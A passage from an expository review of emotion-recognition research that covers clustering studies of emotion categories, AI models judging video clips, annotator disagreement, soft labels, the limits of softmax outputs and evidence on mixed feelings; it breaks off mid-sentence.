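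Forty-six people wore heart sensors over three weeks. Whenever the time between heartbeats changed markedly for more than eight seconds while a person was still, a phone asked what they were feeling, and they answered in their own words. The labels therefore came from the participants, which addresses the common complaint that researchers impose them. Azari and colleagues trained a network on six heart measures to pick among each person's three most frequent words, and it was right 47.1 percent of the time. Comparing that score with one in three would be misleading because people used some words more often than others. If someone wrote "calm" eight times in ten, a program could score 80 percent by always answering "calm". The researchers therefore retrained the network 1,000 times on shuffled labels, and the real score fell in the top 5 percent of the shuffled scores. For one participant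 the network reached 82 percent, though it covered only three of the 26 emotion words that person used. Clustering found different numbers of groups in different people, and the same word was spread over several groups.

The last dataset was the video ratings from which Cowen and Keltner had derived their 27 categories. Azari and colleagues labelled each clip with the word viewers had ticked most often. They kept only words that were the top choice for at least 2.9 percent of clips, which left nine words and 908 clips. Given the clips' ratings on the 14 scales, a network predicted the right word 47 percent of the time, compared with the 11 percent expected from guessing. The mixture model found three clusters in the same ratings.

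| Data | Classes | Classifier's accuracy | Guessing | Clusters found without labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans, 16 people | Fear, happiness, sadness | 46.1% | 33.3% | One in eight people, two in six, three in two |
| Heart measures, 46 people | Each person's three commonest words | 47.1% | Lower; estimated by shuffling labels | Varied by person, such as four, five or seven |
| Ratings of 908 clips on 14 scales | Nine emotion words | 47.0% | 11.1% | Three |

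In all three cases the classifier beat chance, but the clusters did not match the labels. Azari and colleagues give two explanations and say they can't choose between them from their results. The emotion words may name natural categories that clustering missed because the measurements were too noisy or too few. Brain and heart activity also vary with the time of day and recent meals, and a clustering program isn't told which differences matter to the researcher. Alternatively, each word may cover a varied population of instances, as Barrett holds, and the classifier may have relied on some feature that the chosen scenarios happened to share. In support of the second explanation, they cite an earlier analysis of many brain studies, in which a program could also identify above chance the type of stimulus and the method used to provoke the emotion. A classifier trained on such data may be partly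 recognising the laboratory method.

One of their analyses weakens Cowen and Keltner's result less than it appears to. Azari and colleagues ran the yes-or-no answers for the 34 emotion words through a topic model, a method for finding themes in collections of documents, and could not reduce the words to a smaller set of clusters. They describe this as inconsistent with the earlier result, but Cowen and Keltner had denied finding clusters. The failure to reduce the 34 words to a few is a problem mainly for anyone who wants to use only six.

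### Whether clustering is a fair test

Clustering doesn't need labels, but someone still has to choose what to measure and what counts as similar. Suppose three people have heart rates of 70, 72 and 90 beats a minute, and the first and third are smiling (coded as 1) while the second is not (0). The straight-line distance between the first and second is √(2² + 1²), or about 2.2, and between the first and third it is 20, so a program that groups by distance puts the first two together. If the same heart rates are recorded in beats per second, the distances become about 1.0 and 0.33, and the program groups the two smilers instead. Analysts can rescale their measurements to avoid this, but they are then still deciding how much smiling should count relative to heart rate.

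In Azari's third dataset, one of the three clusters mixed clips labelled adoration, aesthetic appreciation, awe, nostalgia, romance and sexual desire. These are the six broadly pleasant labels of the nine, and the others are anxiety, disgust and fear. The program seems to have sorted the clips largely by pleasantness, which is unsurprising because valence is one of the input scales.

Real categories can also overlap too much for clustering to separate them. Take two equally common groups whose measurements follow bell curves of the same width, with averages d standard deviations apart. The best possible classifier draws its line halfway between them and is right with probability

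$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{2}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve lying below z. At d = 1 the classifier is right 69 percent of the time, and at d = 2 it is right 84 percent of the time. But if someone pools the two groups and removes the labels, the measurements form a single hump until d exceeds 2. A program would need a great deal of data to notice that there were two groups. Accuracies of 46 or 47 percent among three classes imply heavy overlap, so clustering might well have missed the categories in Azari's brain and heart data even if basic emotion theory were true.

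Azari and colleagues anticipated part of this. They tested their method on artificial brain scans containing three groups, and it recovered the groups even when the signal was weaker than in any published study they knew of, though its accuracy at that level was only 40 percent, against 33 percent for guessing. However, each emotion in the artificial scans had its own fixed set of active regions, which is the simplest form of the theory and one that few of its current defenders hold. The brain test favoured the categories in one respect, because the model allowed the mixture of clusters to differ between fear, happiness and sadness trials, which should have helped the clusters match the labels.

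Clusters that matched the emotion words in one person after another, without the researcher steering the program towards them, would be strong evidence for the categories, but failing to find such clusters is much weaker evidence against the categories.

### Five brains and 34 emotion words

In 2020 Horikawa and colleagues scanned five people in Japan while each watched 2,196 silent clips from Cowen and Keltner's collection. They concluded that clusters of brain activity corresponded to the 34 emotion words that American viewers had used to rate the clips. Westlin, Singh and colleagues reanalysed the scans in *Exploring Theory-Laden Observations in the Brain Basis of Emotional Experience* (2025). Barrett was again the senior author.

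They criticize three choices Horikawa's team made. The team told the program to find 27 clusters in every participant, a number taken from Cowen and Keltner's paper, though it also tried 15 and 50. It used only the points in the brain whose activity the emotion ratings predicted best. It also counted any rating above zero as a yes, which treated slight fear and terror as the same. The second choice matters most, because if an analyst first discards the parts of the brain that have little to do with the ratings, clusters in what remains will tend to follow the ratings.

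Westlin and colleagues kept data from the whole brain, about 1.08 million points per clip, and compressed it into 279 numbers that preserved at least 95 percent of the variation. They then fitted a mixture model that allowed up to 30 clusters, and it found between 11 and 14 per person. The clusters were fairly stable, since groupings from different starting positions agreed at 0.85 on a scale where 1 means identical. But they differed from person to person and shared almost no information with the emotion ratings.

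The paper also reports that clusters from different people had, on average, only 7.3 percent of their clips in common. That average would be low even if people agreed perfectly. If two people each had 12 equal clusters that matched perfectly, each cluster would overlap completely with one of the other person's and not at all with the remaining 11, for an average of about 8 percent. The standard deviation in that case would be about 28 percentage points, but the observed one was 7.8. Two of the five participants also had no cluster that shared even 40 percent of its clips with anyone else's. These two findings support the conclusion that the groupings were largely individual better than the average does.

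It is harder to say what the clusters reflected. Westlin and colleagues tested emotion ratings, ratings of valence, arousal and similar qualities, and the objects and actions in the clips, and all of these had almost nothing in common with the clusters. By far the best matches were the scanning session, at 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the run within it, at 0.17. Both figures are low, as the researchers say, but the session figure is about thirteen times the average for the emotion words. This comparison is rough because each emotion word entered the calculation separately. Even so, it suggests that the clusters partly recorded which day a person was in the scanner. This fits Azari's first explanation, that a program looking for the largest differences may find ones that have nothing to do with feeling.

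Neither analysis used the five people's own reports of what they felt. The ratings came from other viewers, on another continent, and averaging them hides any disagreement among those viewers. Westlin and colleagues call this the main limitation of the data. They did not re-examine Horikawa's other main results, in which brain activity predicted the emotion ratings and the ratings predicted brain activity. Those results came from supervised analyses and still show that the ratings carry information about the scans.

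### Asking a model which clip is the odd one out

Large AI models seemed to offer a way to avoid rating scales. In *Bridging the behavior-neural gap*, Du, Lu and colleagues (2025) showed Qwen2-VL, a model that takes in both video and text, three clips at a time from the same collection and had it pick the odd one out. It made 7.1 million such choices, and Llama-3.1, a text-only model, made 5.5 million from written descriptions of the clips.

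The researchers then looked for a short list of numbers for each clip that would reproduce the choices. Each clip i received 30 numbers, none negative, written as x_i. The method scores the similarity of two clips by multiplying their lists entry by entry and adding up the products. It then applies softmax to the three possible pairs, so that the chance of keeping i and j together and rejecting k is

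$$p(i,j \mid i,j,k) = \frac{e^{x_i \cdot x_j}}{e^{x_i \cdot x_j} + e^{x_i \cdot x_k} + e^{x_j \cdot x_k}}$$

The formula uses no emotion labels, but the 30 dimensions still matched the emotion words people had used for the clips better than they matched scales such as valence. The dimensions also blurred into one another. One went with anxiety, excitement and fear together, and 13 of the video model's 30 mixed emotion words with scales. A simple program that used the 30 numbers to guess a clip's top-rated emotion word had the right word among its first three guesses 70 percent of the time. Du and colleagues conclude that the model organises emotion around categories joined by gradients, as Cowen and Keltner proposed for people. They also report that the model's map matched activity in the five Japanese viewers' brains better than maps built from human ratings did.

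This is weaker evidence that the categories exist apart from labels than the absence of labels suggests. The models had learned from enormous amounts of human writing, in which emotions such as "fear" and "awe" are already sorted and named. Cowen and Keltner had chosen the clips to fit 34 of those emotion words. The researchers then interpreted the dimensions by comparing them with ratings on the same 34 words and 14 scales, and counted a dimension as interpretable if it correlated with any of them above 0.1, a very low threshold. They did not examine the network's inner workings, so the dimensions describe only the model's choices.

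The comparison with people is also limited because no human judges did the odd-one-out task. Du and colleagues simulated their choices from the earlier ratings, so the "human" map has all the limits of the rating scales it was supposed to be compared with. The model may also have matched brain activity better partly because it was given the clips as input. Two clips of dogs look alike, and a viewer's brain responds to the dogs as well as to any amusement. High-level visual areas were among those where the model did best, though its advantage extended to regions involved in thinking about other people.

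### Why machine learning has not settled it

Northeastern Global News reported in November 2026 that scientists had hoped AI would end the argument over emotion categories, but that Barrett thinks it has not. She and her colleagues explain why in a *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* article that reviews machine-learning studies from both camps. InternetUA's *Від усмішки Мони Лізи до судових вироків* (2026) summarises the article as saying that the models reproduced the assumptions and examples the researchers had supplied. Horikawa's 27 clusters are a clear example. Studies from Barrett's side are open to the same criticism, and Westlin and colleagues concede that their analysis is only as good as its modelling assumptions.

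Barrett and Theriault trace the stalemate to a philosophical disagreement. In one tradition, "anger" names a type that exists whether or not anyone perceives it, while in the other it names varied events that always involve a perceiver. They describe a pooled analysis of about 100 studies in which 22,000 people from 20 countries labelled posed scowls as anger more often than chance. A researcher in the first tradition concludes that people everywhere recognise anger. One in the second suspects that scowls look like anger under the conditions of that experiment, and tries to identify those conditions.

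Neither side has given way in the dispute over whether emotion categories are found in the data or supplied by the labels, but the two views could be tested against each other. Barrett and her colleagues recommend testing the same varied data, including voice, words and context, under different theories. According to *Naturalistic multimodal emotion data*, Cowen and colleagues trained a network on people's emotion ratings of 186,744 clips of faces and then ran it on six million videos from 144 countries. Sixteen kinds of expression turned up in similar settings around the world, such as weddings, sports competitions and fireworks. The labels came from people looking at faces, so the study concerns perceived emotion. But its categories also predicted the occasion, which was not in the labels, and this supports them in a way that a classifier's accuracy on held-out faces can't. Researchers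 could run the same test on valence and arousal, or on descriptions of what each person was trying to do, and see which predicts the occasion best.

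## What is lost when mixed or continuous feelings get one label

An emotion label can predict the occasion, such as a wedding, and still misdescribe the people there. The father of a bride may be happy for her and sad that she is leaving home, but a classifier with seven classes has to pick one word for his face. Part of what he feels is already lost when annotators vote on his photograph, and more is lost in the classifier's output; both losses can be measured.

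### The vote

Suppose 20 annotators look at the photograph, and nine choose happy, eight sad and three neutral. Information theorists measure this kind of spread as *entropy*, in bits:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k = 0.45 \times 1.15 + 0.40 \times 1.32 + 0.15 \times 2.74 \approx 1.46$$

Here p_k is the share of annotators who chose class k. A unanimous panel has an entropy of 0, and a panel split evenly between two classes has 1 bit.

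The dataset records "happy", the most common vote, although 11 of the 20 annotators chose something else. A single label has no spread, so the 1.46 bits of entropy in the votes are lost. If one annotator had switched from happy to sad, the label would have been "sad". If these shares hold among annotators generally, a new panel of 20 would choose "happy" about 55 percent of the time and "sad" about 36 percent, and would tie in nearly all the remaining cases.

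Real panels are usually smaller and often just as divided. IEMOCAP, a widely used set of acted conversations, has three annotators for most utterances. *Estimating the Uncertainty in Emotion Class Labels with Utterance-Specific Dirichlet Priors* (2022) counts 10,039 utterances. All three annotators agreed on 2,383 of them (24 percent), two of three agreed on 5,149 (51 percent), and 2,507 (25 percent) had no single majority label. Researchers who use majority labels often ignore the last group. Of the 7,532 utterances that do get a label, about two-thirds had a dissenting vote, and the label does not distinguish them from the unanimous ones.

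In *Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations*, Ben Khalifa, Bezançon and colleagues (2026) re-annotated 200 utterances each from IEMOCAP and three other conversation datasets. Four new people gave each utterance one label from the dataset's own list, and the original label counted as a fifth vote. At least four of the five votes agreed on only 35 percent of the utterances, and most of those were neutral. Utterances with labels such as fear, disgust and sadness mostly had three or fewer matching votes.

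They also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is how often two annotators agree and p_e is how often they would agree by chance. Averaged over pairs of annotators, kappa was .43 for MELD, .29 for DailyDialog, .27 for IEMOCAP and .14 for EmoryNLP. MELD and EmoryNLP both use dialogues from the television series *Friends*. If chance agreement were 20 percent, a kappa of .27 would mean that two annotators agreed about 42 percent of the time.

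Ben Khalifa and colleagues conclude that many utterances support several plausible emotions. They are probably right, but a low kappa can have other causes. EmoryNLP's label set includes "powerful" and "peaceful", which are hard to tell apart from other labels in a line of sitcom dialogue. The researchers made sure every emotion appeared in their samples, which probably gave rare and difficult labels more weight than they have in the full datasets. Annotators can also disagree when a speaker has one clear feeling but expresses it poorly, so a divided vote is evidence about perceived emotion and doesn't establish that the speaker had mixed feelings.

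A unanimous vote can also hide mixed feelings. All 20 annotators might notice that the father looks both happy and sad, judge the happiness stronger, and choose happy. The spread would be 0 bits, and even a soft label, which keeps each emotion's share of the votes, would record pure happiness. IEMOCAP's annotators could give more than one label, but did so in only 1,272 of 30,117 evaluations (about 4 percent).

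### What training does with a divided vote

The majority label also changes what the network learns. Suppose a network correctly estimates the share of annotators who chose each label for the father's face, giving 0.45 to happy. Because the recorded label is "happy", the network's penalty is −ln 0.45, or about 0.80, whereas a network that put everything on happy would have a penalty of zero. For this photograph, training therefore favours the less accurate description of how people see it.

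Over a large dataset, the effect of using one label is less simple, because similar faces get different majority labels and the network partly averages them. *SHALA-LLM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how far a general-purpose AI model, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, moved from the spread of human judgements when it was trained towards the majority answer. The paper used the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap.

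On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, with 100 human judgements for each item, training on majority labels raised the model's accuracy at predicting the majority choice from .603 to .699. It also raised the distance between the model's predictions and the distribution of human judgements from .375 to .477. On MSP-Podcast, a large set of emotional speech, training on majority labels lowered that distance from .640 to .580. The untrained model was so far from the annotators there that learning even their majority choices probably helped. So training on majority labels doesn't always move a model away from the annotators' collective judgement, but it doesn't train the model to match how their votes divided.

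### One class out of seven

The system outputs only its top class. With seven classes, that label carries at most log₂ 7, or 2.81 bits, on average, a maximum reached when all seven are equally likely. Most systems' labels carry less because some classes are much more common than others. Ben Khalifa and colleagues found that 83 percent of the utterances in DailyDialog are neutral. Even if the other six classes were equally common, the average label would carry only about 1.09 bits.

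Six emotions form 15 pairs, but a list of six classes has no class for any pair, such as happy and sad. *Revisiting Emotions Representation for Recognition in the Wild* compares using a single label to calling a cyan object either green or blue. A single class also doesn't record intensity, so mild irritation and rage are both labeled "anger".

A single label also hides how an emotion changes over time. Larsen and colleagues, who compared ready-made classifiers for text, voice and face, ran a face model on IEMOCAP frame by frame and found that its top emotion often changed in the middle of an utterance. The entropy of the model's output was higher around these changes, which they read as a sign that the emotion itself is more ambiguous there. But part of that increase is mathematically unavoidable, because when one class overtakes another, the two must have nearly equal probabilities, which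 raises entropy. The changes themselves are better evidence of what is lost, because a label for the whole utterance records none of them.

People may agree on how an emotion changes even when they disagree on its level. Suppose one annotator rates a speaker's arousal at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 over three moments, and another rates it at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. Their ratings are always 0.4 apart, but both saw the same rise. Wu, Barthet and colleagues (2025) argue in *Emotions as Ambiguity-aware Ordinal Representations* that such changes deserve modelling in their own right, and cite findings that people judge them more consistently than absolute levels. If the same two annotators had to choose one word for the clip, the first might say "neutral" and the second "angry", and the vote would record their disagreement but not the rise they both saw.

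### What softmax cannot tell apart

A developer can report all seven softmax numbers instead of the top class. That keeps more, but not enough to describe the father.

Suppose the network gives one face raw scores of 5 for happy, 5 for sad and 0 for each of the other five classes. Raising e to these scores gives 148.4 twice and 1 five times, for a total of 301.8. Happy and sad each get 148.4 / 301.8, or .49, and each of the others gets .003. Another face gets raw scores of 0 for happy, 0 for sad and −5 for each of the others. The total is 2 + 5 × 0.0067, or 2.034, so happy and sad again get .49 each and the others get .003 each.

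| Raw scores | Happy | Sad | Each of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 for happy and sad, 0 for the rest | .49 | .49 | .003 |
| 0 for happy and sad, −5 for the rest | .49 | .49 | .003 |

Two faces can get the same output when the gaps between their raw scores are the same, even if the scores themselves differ. If a high raw score means strong evidence for a class, one face may have strong signs of two emotions, while the other has no particular sign of either and only evidence against the rest. The raw scores would not reliably distinguish these cases, because the training penalty depends on the same gaps and so gives the overall level of the scores no fixed meaning.

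Researchers who study uncertainty in classifiers call conflicting evidence *dissonance* and missing evidence *vacuity*. *Multidimensional Uncertainty-Aware Evidential Neural Networks* (2020) illustrates the difference with three classes and a count of evidence for each, starting at 1. Counts of (50, 50, 50) mean there is plenty of conflicting evidence, and counts of (1, 1, 1) mean there is no evidence. Both give each class a probability of one-third and so have the same entropy, but their vacuity, the number of classes divided by the total count, is 0.02 in the first case and 1 in the second. *Uncertainty-Aware Reliable Text Classification* (2021) makes the same point with two classes, using counts of (50, 50) and (1, 1).

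A classifier's evidence can be both conflicting and incomplete. *Visualizing Uncertainty* (2026) describes a brain scan from an Alzheimer's study for which the evidence was both in conflict (0.71) and partly missing (0.37). The same could easily happen with a face half hidden behind a bouquet.

Softmax outputs sum to one because they are probabilities of alternatives, so .49 for happy and .49 for sad can't distinguish a person who is both from a person who is one or the other. Suppose people in two cities make the same ambiguous face. In the first city, everyone who makes it is happy and sad at once, and annotators, who must pick one word, split evenly. In the second, half the people who make it are only happy and half are only sad, and annotators who know the context label each person correctly. A network whose only input is the face gets half "happy" and half "sad" labels in both cities.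 In both, its average loss is lowest, at 0.69, when it outputs .5 for each label. More data from either city won't help, because both produce the same mix of labels for the same face.

### What "0.6 sad" might mean

Users of these systems see numbers like "0.6 sad" more often than raw scores, and the number has at least four possible meanings.

| Reading | Meaning of "0.6 sad" | How to check it |
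|---|---|---|
| Probability | "Sad" is the correct label for six in ten of the items with this score | Collect items that scored 0.6 and count the sad ones |
| Share of annotators | Six annotators in ten would choose "sad" | Ask more annotators |
| Intensity | The sadness is 0.6 of the way from none to the strongest possible | Have people rate how strong it is |
| Proportion of a blend | Sadness makes up 60 percent of the emotion and something else the other 40 | Have the person divide up what they feel |

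When a majority vote decides the label, the probability that a face is labeled sad can differ from the share of annotators who would call it sad. If 60 percent of all possible annotators would call a face sad and the rest would call it neutral, a panel of 20 will label it sad about 76 percent of the time and tie 12 percent of the time. A network that predicted the majority label perfectly would therefore give sad a probability well above 0.6. The model in *SHALA-LLM* writes out a list of what the paper calls probabilities, but it is trained to match the share of annotators who chose each class.

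Intensity differs from both probability and share. Someone who is obviously but only faintly sad, and feels no other emotion, might have a probability near 1, a share near 1, an intensity of 0.2 and a blend that is 100 percent sadness. Intensities also don't have to sum to one, as softmax outputs do. A mourner can feel strong grief and strong love for the same person, but softmax can't give both emotions 0.9.

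Researchers sometimes convert ratings of how strongly or clearly a face shows each emotion into numbers that add up to 1, like probabilities. In *Revisiting Emotions Representation*, users rated each of seven emotions in a face on its own slider, from 0 for absent to 1 for very clear. If the ratings added up to 1 or more, the researchers divided each one by the total. If they added up to less than 1, the researchers assigned the remainder to "neutral". A face rated 1.0 for happy and 1.0 for sad becomes .5 and .5. So does a face rated 0.5 for each, although it shows the two emotions half as clearly. A face rated 0.2 for each becomes 60 percent neutral. A reader who took these numbers for probabilities would conclude that the first face has an even chance of being happy or sad, when users had rated both emotions very clear.

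Some participants report blends directly. In *HRV-Based Recognition of Complex Emotions*, a study of heart rhythms, people described what they felt as percentages. For what the study calls "positive sadness", which people often describe as being moved, they reported 52 percent sadness and 34 percent joy on average. For "negative sadness" they reported 83 percent sadness, with some anger and fear. The averages for positive sadness could come from people who all felt a similar blend, or from some who felt mostly joy and others who felt mostly sadness, so they don't show how mixed any one person's feelings were.

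### Whether people feel opposite emotions at once

If nobody were ever happy and sad at the same time, scores of .49 for happy and .49 for sad could only mean that the model was uncertain, and a single label would lose much less. Russell's circumplex implies that people can't feel both at once, because it puts happiness and sadness on opposite sides of the circle. By 1999 he and James Carroll had sharpened this into the claim that people who are happy are not sad at all, and vice versa.

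In *Can People Feel Happy and Sad at the Same Time?*, Larsen, McGraw and Cacioppo (2001) tested this on occasions they expected to be bittersweet. (This is Jeff Larsen, not Anders Larsen of the 2026 paper.) They used a question format that Russell's side had devised. On an ordinary scale from "not happy" to "happy", many people treat the bottom as meaning sad, which can make them appear to have mixed feelings when they don't. So the researchers first asked "Do you feel happy?", yes or no, and only people who said yes rated how happy they were. They asked about sadness separately, in the same way.

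The first survey was in March 1999 at an Ohio cinema showing *Life Is Beautiful*, a comedy about a father who hides the truth from his son in a concentration camp. Of the 70 people surveyed on the way in, 10 percent said they felt both happy and sad, compared with 44 percent of the 107 surveyed on the way out. Among first-year students, the figure was 16 percent on an ordinary day and 54 percent on the day they moved out of their dormitories. Among students in Chicago, it was 20 percent on an ordinary day and 50 percent on graduation day.

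Reports of being both calm and tense, or both excited and depressed, did not increase significantly on any of the three occasions, so it is unlikely that people were simply saying yes to more questions on an emotional day. Two other results fit less well with mixed happy and sad feelings. Only 8 percent felt both pleased and displeased after the film, against 6 percent before it, although those words are close to happy and sad on Russell's circle. The students moving out also rated themselves no more "bittersweet" than students on an ordinary day. Larsen, McGraw and Cacioppo suggest that the students may not have known the word well.

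Later experiments mostly support the effect. *Eliciting mixed emotions* (Berrios, Totterdell and Kellett, 2015) pooled 63 experiments that tried to produce mixed feelings with films, music, pictures or advertisements. The average effect was 0.77 standard deviations. If the scores follow bell curves, about 78 percent of people in the mixed condition reported more mixture than the average person in the comparison condition. The effect also appeared for other pairs, such as fear with happiness and disgust with amusement. It was smaller when researchers scored mixture as the lower of the two ratings (a happiness of 4 and a sadness of 2 counts as 2) and larger when they asked people directly whether their feelings were mixed. Direct questions are the most likely to suggest the answer, so the smaller estimates are more trustworthy.

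Russell accepts that people give these answers but disputes what they are reporting. In his theory, core affect is a single state at any moment, so it can't be pleasant and unpleasant at once. But a person can *judge* one event to have good and bad sides, as when someone leaves a cinema feeling sad and thinking the film was wonderful. If the survey picks up both the feeling and the judgement, the person appears to have two feelings. People may also switch quickly between happy and sad, then describe the whole minute when asked how they feel now. He adds that about half the participants reported no mixed feelings, even on occasions chosen to produce them.

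Berrios and colleagues describe a method for recording feelings as they happen, in which participants hold down one button while they feel good and another while they feel bad. Participants do hold both at once, but Russell argues that a person who switches often between the two feelings will also hold both buttons down during the switches. He cites work in which people reported simultaneous opposite feelings less often when the reports covered shorter periods. Neither method can settle whether two feelings occur at the same instant, and it is not obvious that any self-report could.

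It is unsettled whether people feel happiness and sadness at the same time or switch between them, but the answer matters less for a classifier because annotators label a whole utterance or a clip that lasts several seconds. If a bride's father switches between the two feelings four times in a clip, a single label is as incomplete as it would be if he felt both throughout.

Russell's theory permits two emotion words at once. He treats "fear" and "excitement" as scripts that a person's state can resemble, and the state of someone on a roller coaster can resemble both. Izard, who was on the other side of the main dispute over emotion categories, thought basic emotions could blend. The rule of one label per item comes from the way researchers collect and score data, not from either theory.

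Russell's objection does matter for systems that replace labels with valence. If opposite feelings can occur together, a strongly mixed state falls in the middle of a single scale from unpleasant to pleasant, and so does indifference. *Introducing the trier univalence neutrality ambivalence (TUNA) database* reports this problem with pictures of food. Ratings on one valence scale could not distinguish pictures that people felt neutral about from pictures that they felt both positive and negative about, such as sweets, although the ambivalent pictures produced more arousal. Russell could call these reactions judgements of the pictures and keep his single scale for feeling. Whether they are judgements or feelings, an engineer needs two scales to tell ambivalence from indifference.

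*Mixed Emotions* (2017) describes a method that samples people's inner experience at random moments. Researchers using it found that most moments contained no feeling, and that when people did have a feeling, it was usually single. Sometimes several emotions formed one blended feeling, and occasionally people had several distinct feelings at once. An earlier study cited by Berrios and colleagues found mixtures of happiness and sadness on almost 14 percent of occasions. A single label may lose little in ordinary moments, but it probably loses the most at weddings, departures and funerals, when someone would most want to know what a person felt.

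People are also less sure of their feelings when the feelings are mixed. In *Individual differences in feelings of certainty surrounding mixed emotions*, Vaccaro, Shakthivel and colleagues (2025) showed 140 students bittersweet film clips and asked how certain they were of how each clip had made them feel. The students then rated how positive and how negative the feeling was, each from 1 to 5. The fitted equation predicts about 85 percent certainty for a student who answered 5 for positive and 1 for negative, and about 70 percent for one who answered 5 for both. A second study with 311 people found the same tendency. Certainty isn't accuracy, but this limits the usual remedy for doubtful labels, which is to ask the person, because people with mixed feelings are less sure what the right label is.

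### What happens when the disputed items go

Researchers can test how much divided labels affect a system's measured accuracy on IEMOCAP by removing the items on which annotators disagreed and scoring the system again. Larsen and colleagues did this for their three classifiers. By their count, annotators fully agreed on about 20 percent of utterances, somewhat below the 2022 count, and nearly 25 percent had no clear majority, the same as in 2022.

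They scored each classifier by its weighted F1. For a class such as "sad", F1 combines the share of items the system labels "sad" that really have that label with the share of sad items it finds, and runs from 0 to 1. The weighted version averages the F1 scores of all classes, giving common classes more weight. The researchers then repeated the scoring with stricter requirements for agreement.

| Utterances kept | Text | Voice | Face |
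|---|---|---|---|
| All | .366 | .332 | .395 |
| At least 60 percent of annotators agree | .373 | .332 | .396 |
| At least 70 percent agree | .376 | .496 | .508 |
| All annotators agree | .394 | .480 | .479 |

The voice model's score rises by half, from .332 to .496, and the face model's by more than a quarter, while the text model's barely changes. Nearly all the improvement appears when the required agreement among annotators rises from 60 to 70 percent. With three annotators, agreement is usually one-third, two-thirds or complete, so this change removes the utterances with a single dissenter, about half the corpus. The better scores therefore apply only to the quarter or so of the speech that people found easy to label.

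A developer can make the same voice model look 50% better by reporting results only on "clear" examples. But in use, the model will also have to score people's ambiguous utterances.

The scores could rise for at least three reasons. Scoring against a disputed label may be unfair, since an answer marked wrong might be the one a dissenting annotator chose. Utterances that everyone agrees on may be more exaggerated and easier to classify. Removing items also changes the proportion of each emotion in the data, which alone can move a weighted score. The filtering doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but checking how often the models' errors match a dissenter's choice would test the first one directly.

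Larsen and colleagues expected agreement on continuous ratings to work as a filter too. IEMOCAP's annotators had also rated valence, arousal and dominance, so they kept only utterances whose ratings were close together. This brought no consistent gain. At the strictest setting, the voice model's score fell from .332 to .289, while the face model's rose from .395 to .419 and the text model's from .366 to .378.

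The result fits poorly with the paper's argument for continuous ratings but doesn't refute it. It means that annotators who give similar ratings may still choose different words, or words a classifier can't predict. Some of the closest agreement may come from bland utterances that everyone rates near the middle of every scale, and those are hard to classify. A fairer test of continuous ratings would use models trained to predict them, but these three models predict categories.

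A larger problem with the comparison is that the three models agreed only slightly more often than chance. All three gave the same label to 4.18 percent of utterances, or 333: 125 happiness, 104 sadness, 67 anger and 37 neutral. Three programs picking at random from seven equally likely classes would all agree about 2 percent of the time and all differ about 61 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent here. Larsen and colleagues conclude that words, voice and face carry distinct emotional signals.

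The design can't support that conclusion. The models had different training data, the face data was faulty, and the label sets differed. The voice model had no "disgust" class, so it could never match the others on disgust. The text model also often answered "neutral", and the voice model tended towards sadness or anger. Any of these could produce disagreement even if the three channels carried the same emotion.

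To measure how much the channels differ, researchers would have to train all three models on the same utterances with the same label set. They would also need a baseline, such as two text models trained on different data. If those two gave different labels nearly as often as the text and voice models do, the difference would come mostly from the training rather than the channel.

Even when the models agree, their label may not match the annotators'. In one IEMOCAP scene, a speaker says, "Look. It's a nice day. Why are we arguing?" with an exaggerated smile. All three models labeled it "happy", while the annotators chose anger or frustration. Frustration is not on any of the standard seven-class lists, so a classifier that uses one of them could not have given that label.

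## Systems that report several labels, scales or free descriptions

A developer could add "frustration" to the list of emotions, but another scene would need yet another label. Most efforts to improve these systems therefore change the form of the answer. A system can report several emotion classes at once, rate the person on continuous scales, or describe the emotion in free text.

### Compound classes and soft labels

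Compound classes are the smallest of these changes to the single label. In 2014 Du, Tao and Martinez proposed classes such as "happily surprised" and "angrily disgusted", which *Revisiting Emotions Representation for Recognition in the Wild* calls preferable to the usual list but still restrictive. A system with such classes can report two emotions at once, but the label doesn't show how strong each emotion is. Each combination also needs its own training images. FER2013 already has few disgusted faces, and dividing them into angry, fearful and surprised kinds of disgust would leave even fewer in each class.

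Soft labels need no new classes, because the network trains on the spread of the annotators' votes. If p_k is the share of annotators who chose class k and q_k is the network's softmax output for it, the penalty is

$$L = -\sum_k p_k \ln q_k = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$$

H(p) is the entropy of the votes, which training can't change. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the network's probabilities match the votes and grows as they move apart. For the bride's father, with votes of .45 happy, .40 sad and .15 neutral, a network that reproduces the votes has a penalty of 1.01, and one that outputs .90, .05 and .05 has a penalty of 1.70. Training on the majority label would give the second network the lower penalty.

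Barsoum and colleagues compared this soft-label loss with three other ways of using the ten votes per face in FER+. The first used the majority label, the second accepted any emotion that more than 30 percent of annotators had chosen, and the third drew a label at random, in proportion to the votes, each time the image came up in training. The soft-label loss and the random draw both beat majority voting by just over one percentage point, although the test counted only the majority label as correct. The 30 percent rule did less well than either of them.

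Training a model on all the listeners' votes (soft labels) instead of only their top choice mostly improves the scores it gives to emotions below its first choice. Giordano and colleagues compared the two methods in matched models of acted Italian speech, using votes from five listeners. Both kinds of model picked the listeners' top choice about equally often. Across the seven emotions, the average score was .731 with top-choice training and .736 with soft labels. But soft labels cut the divergence from the listeners' votes from 1.22 to 0.51. A product that shows only the winning emotion would therefore look almost the same with either method. When two emotions tied, the soft-label models lost marks because they could split their answer between both, while the test accepted only the one chosen by the tie-breaking rule.

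Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, found the same pattern outside emotion, in judgements of politeness, of whether one sentence follows from another, and of ambiguous photographs. Soft labels reduced the divergence by 32 percent on average without lowering accuracy, and the models became more uncertain about items that people disagreed about. They argue that when annotators disagree for good reasons, their votes are the correct target, not a noisy estimate of it.

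The share of listeners who choose each label can serve as a model's target for perceived emotion, but small panels estimate it only roughly. If 60 percent of all listeners would hear joy in a recording, a panel of five will cast exactly three votes for joy only about 35 percent of the time. The shares aren't a sound target for felt emotion, because a man may have no doubt whether he is angry even if ten strangers split evenly over it.

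A soft label also can't distinguish a face that looks both happy and sad from one that divides its viewers. Two changes together would allow it. Annotators have to be free to tick several emotions, and the network has to score each emotion separately, usually with a *sigmoid* in place of softmax:

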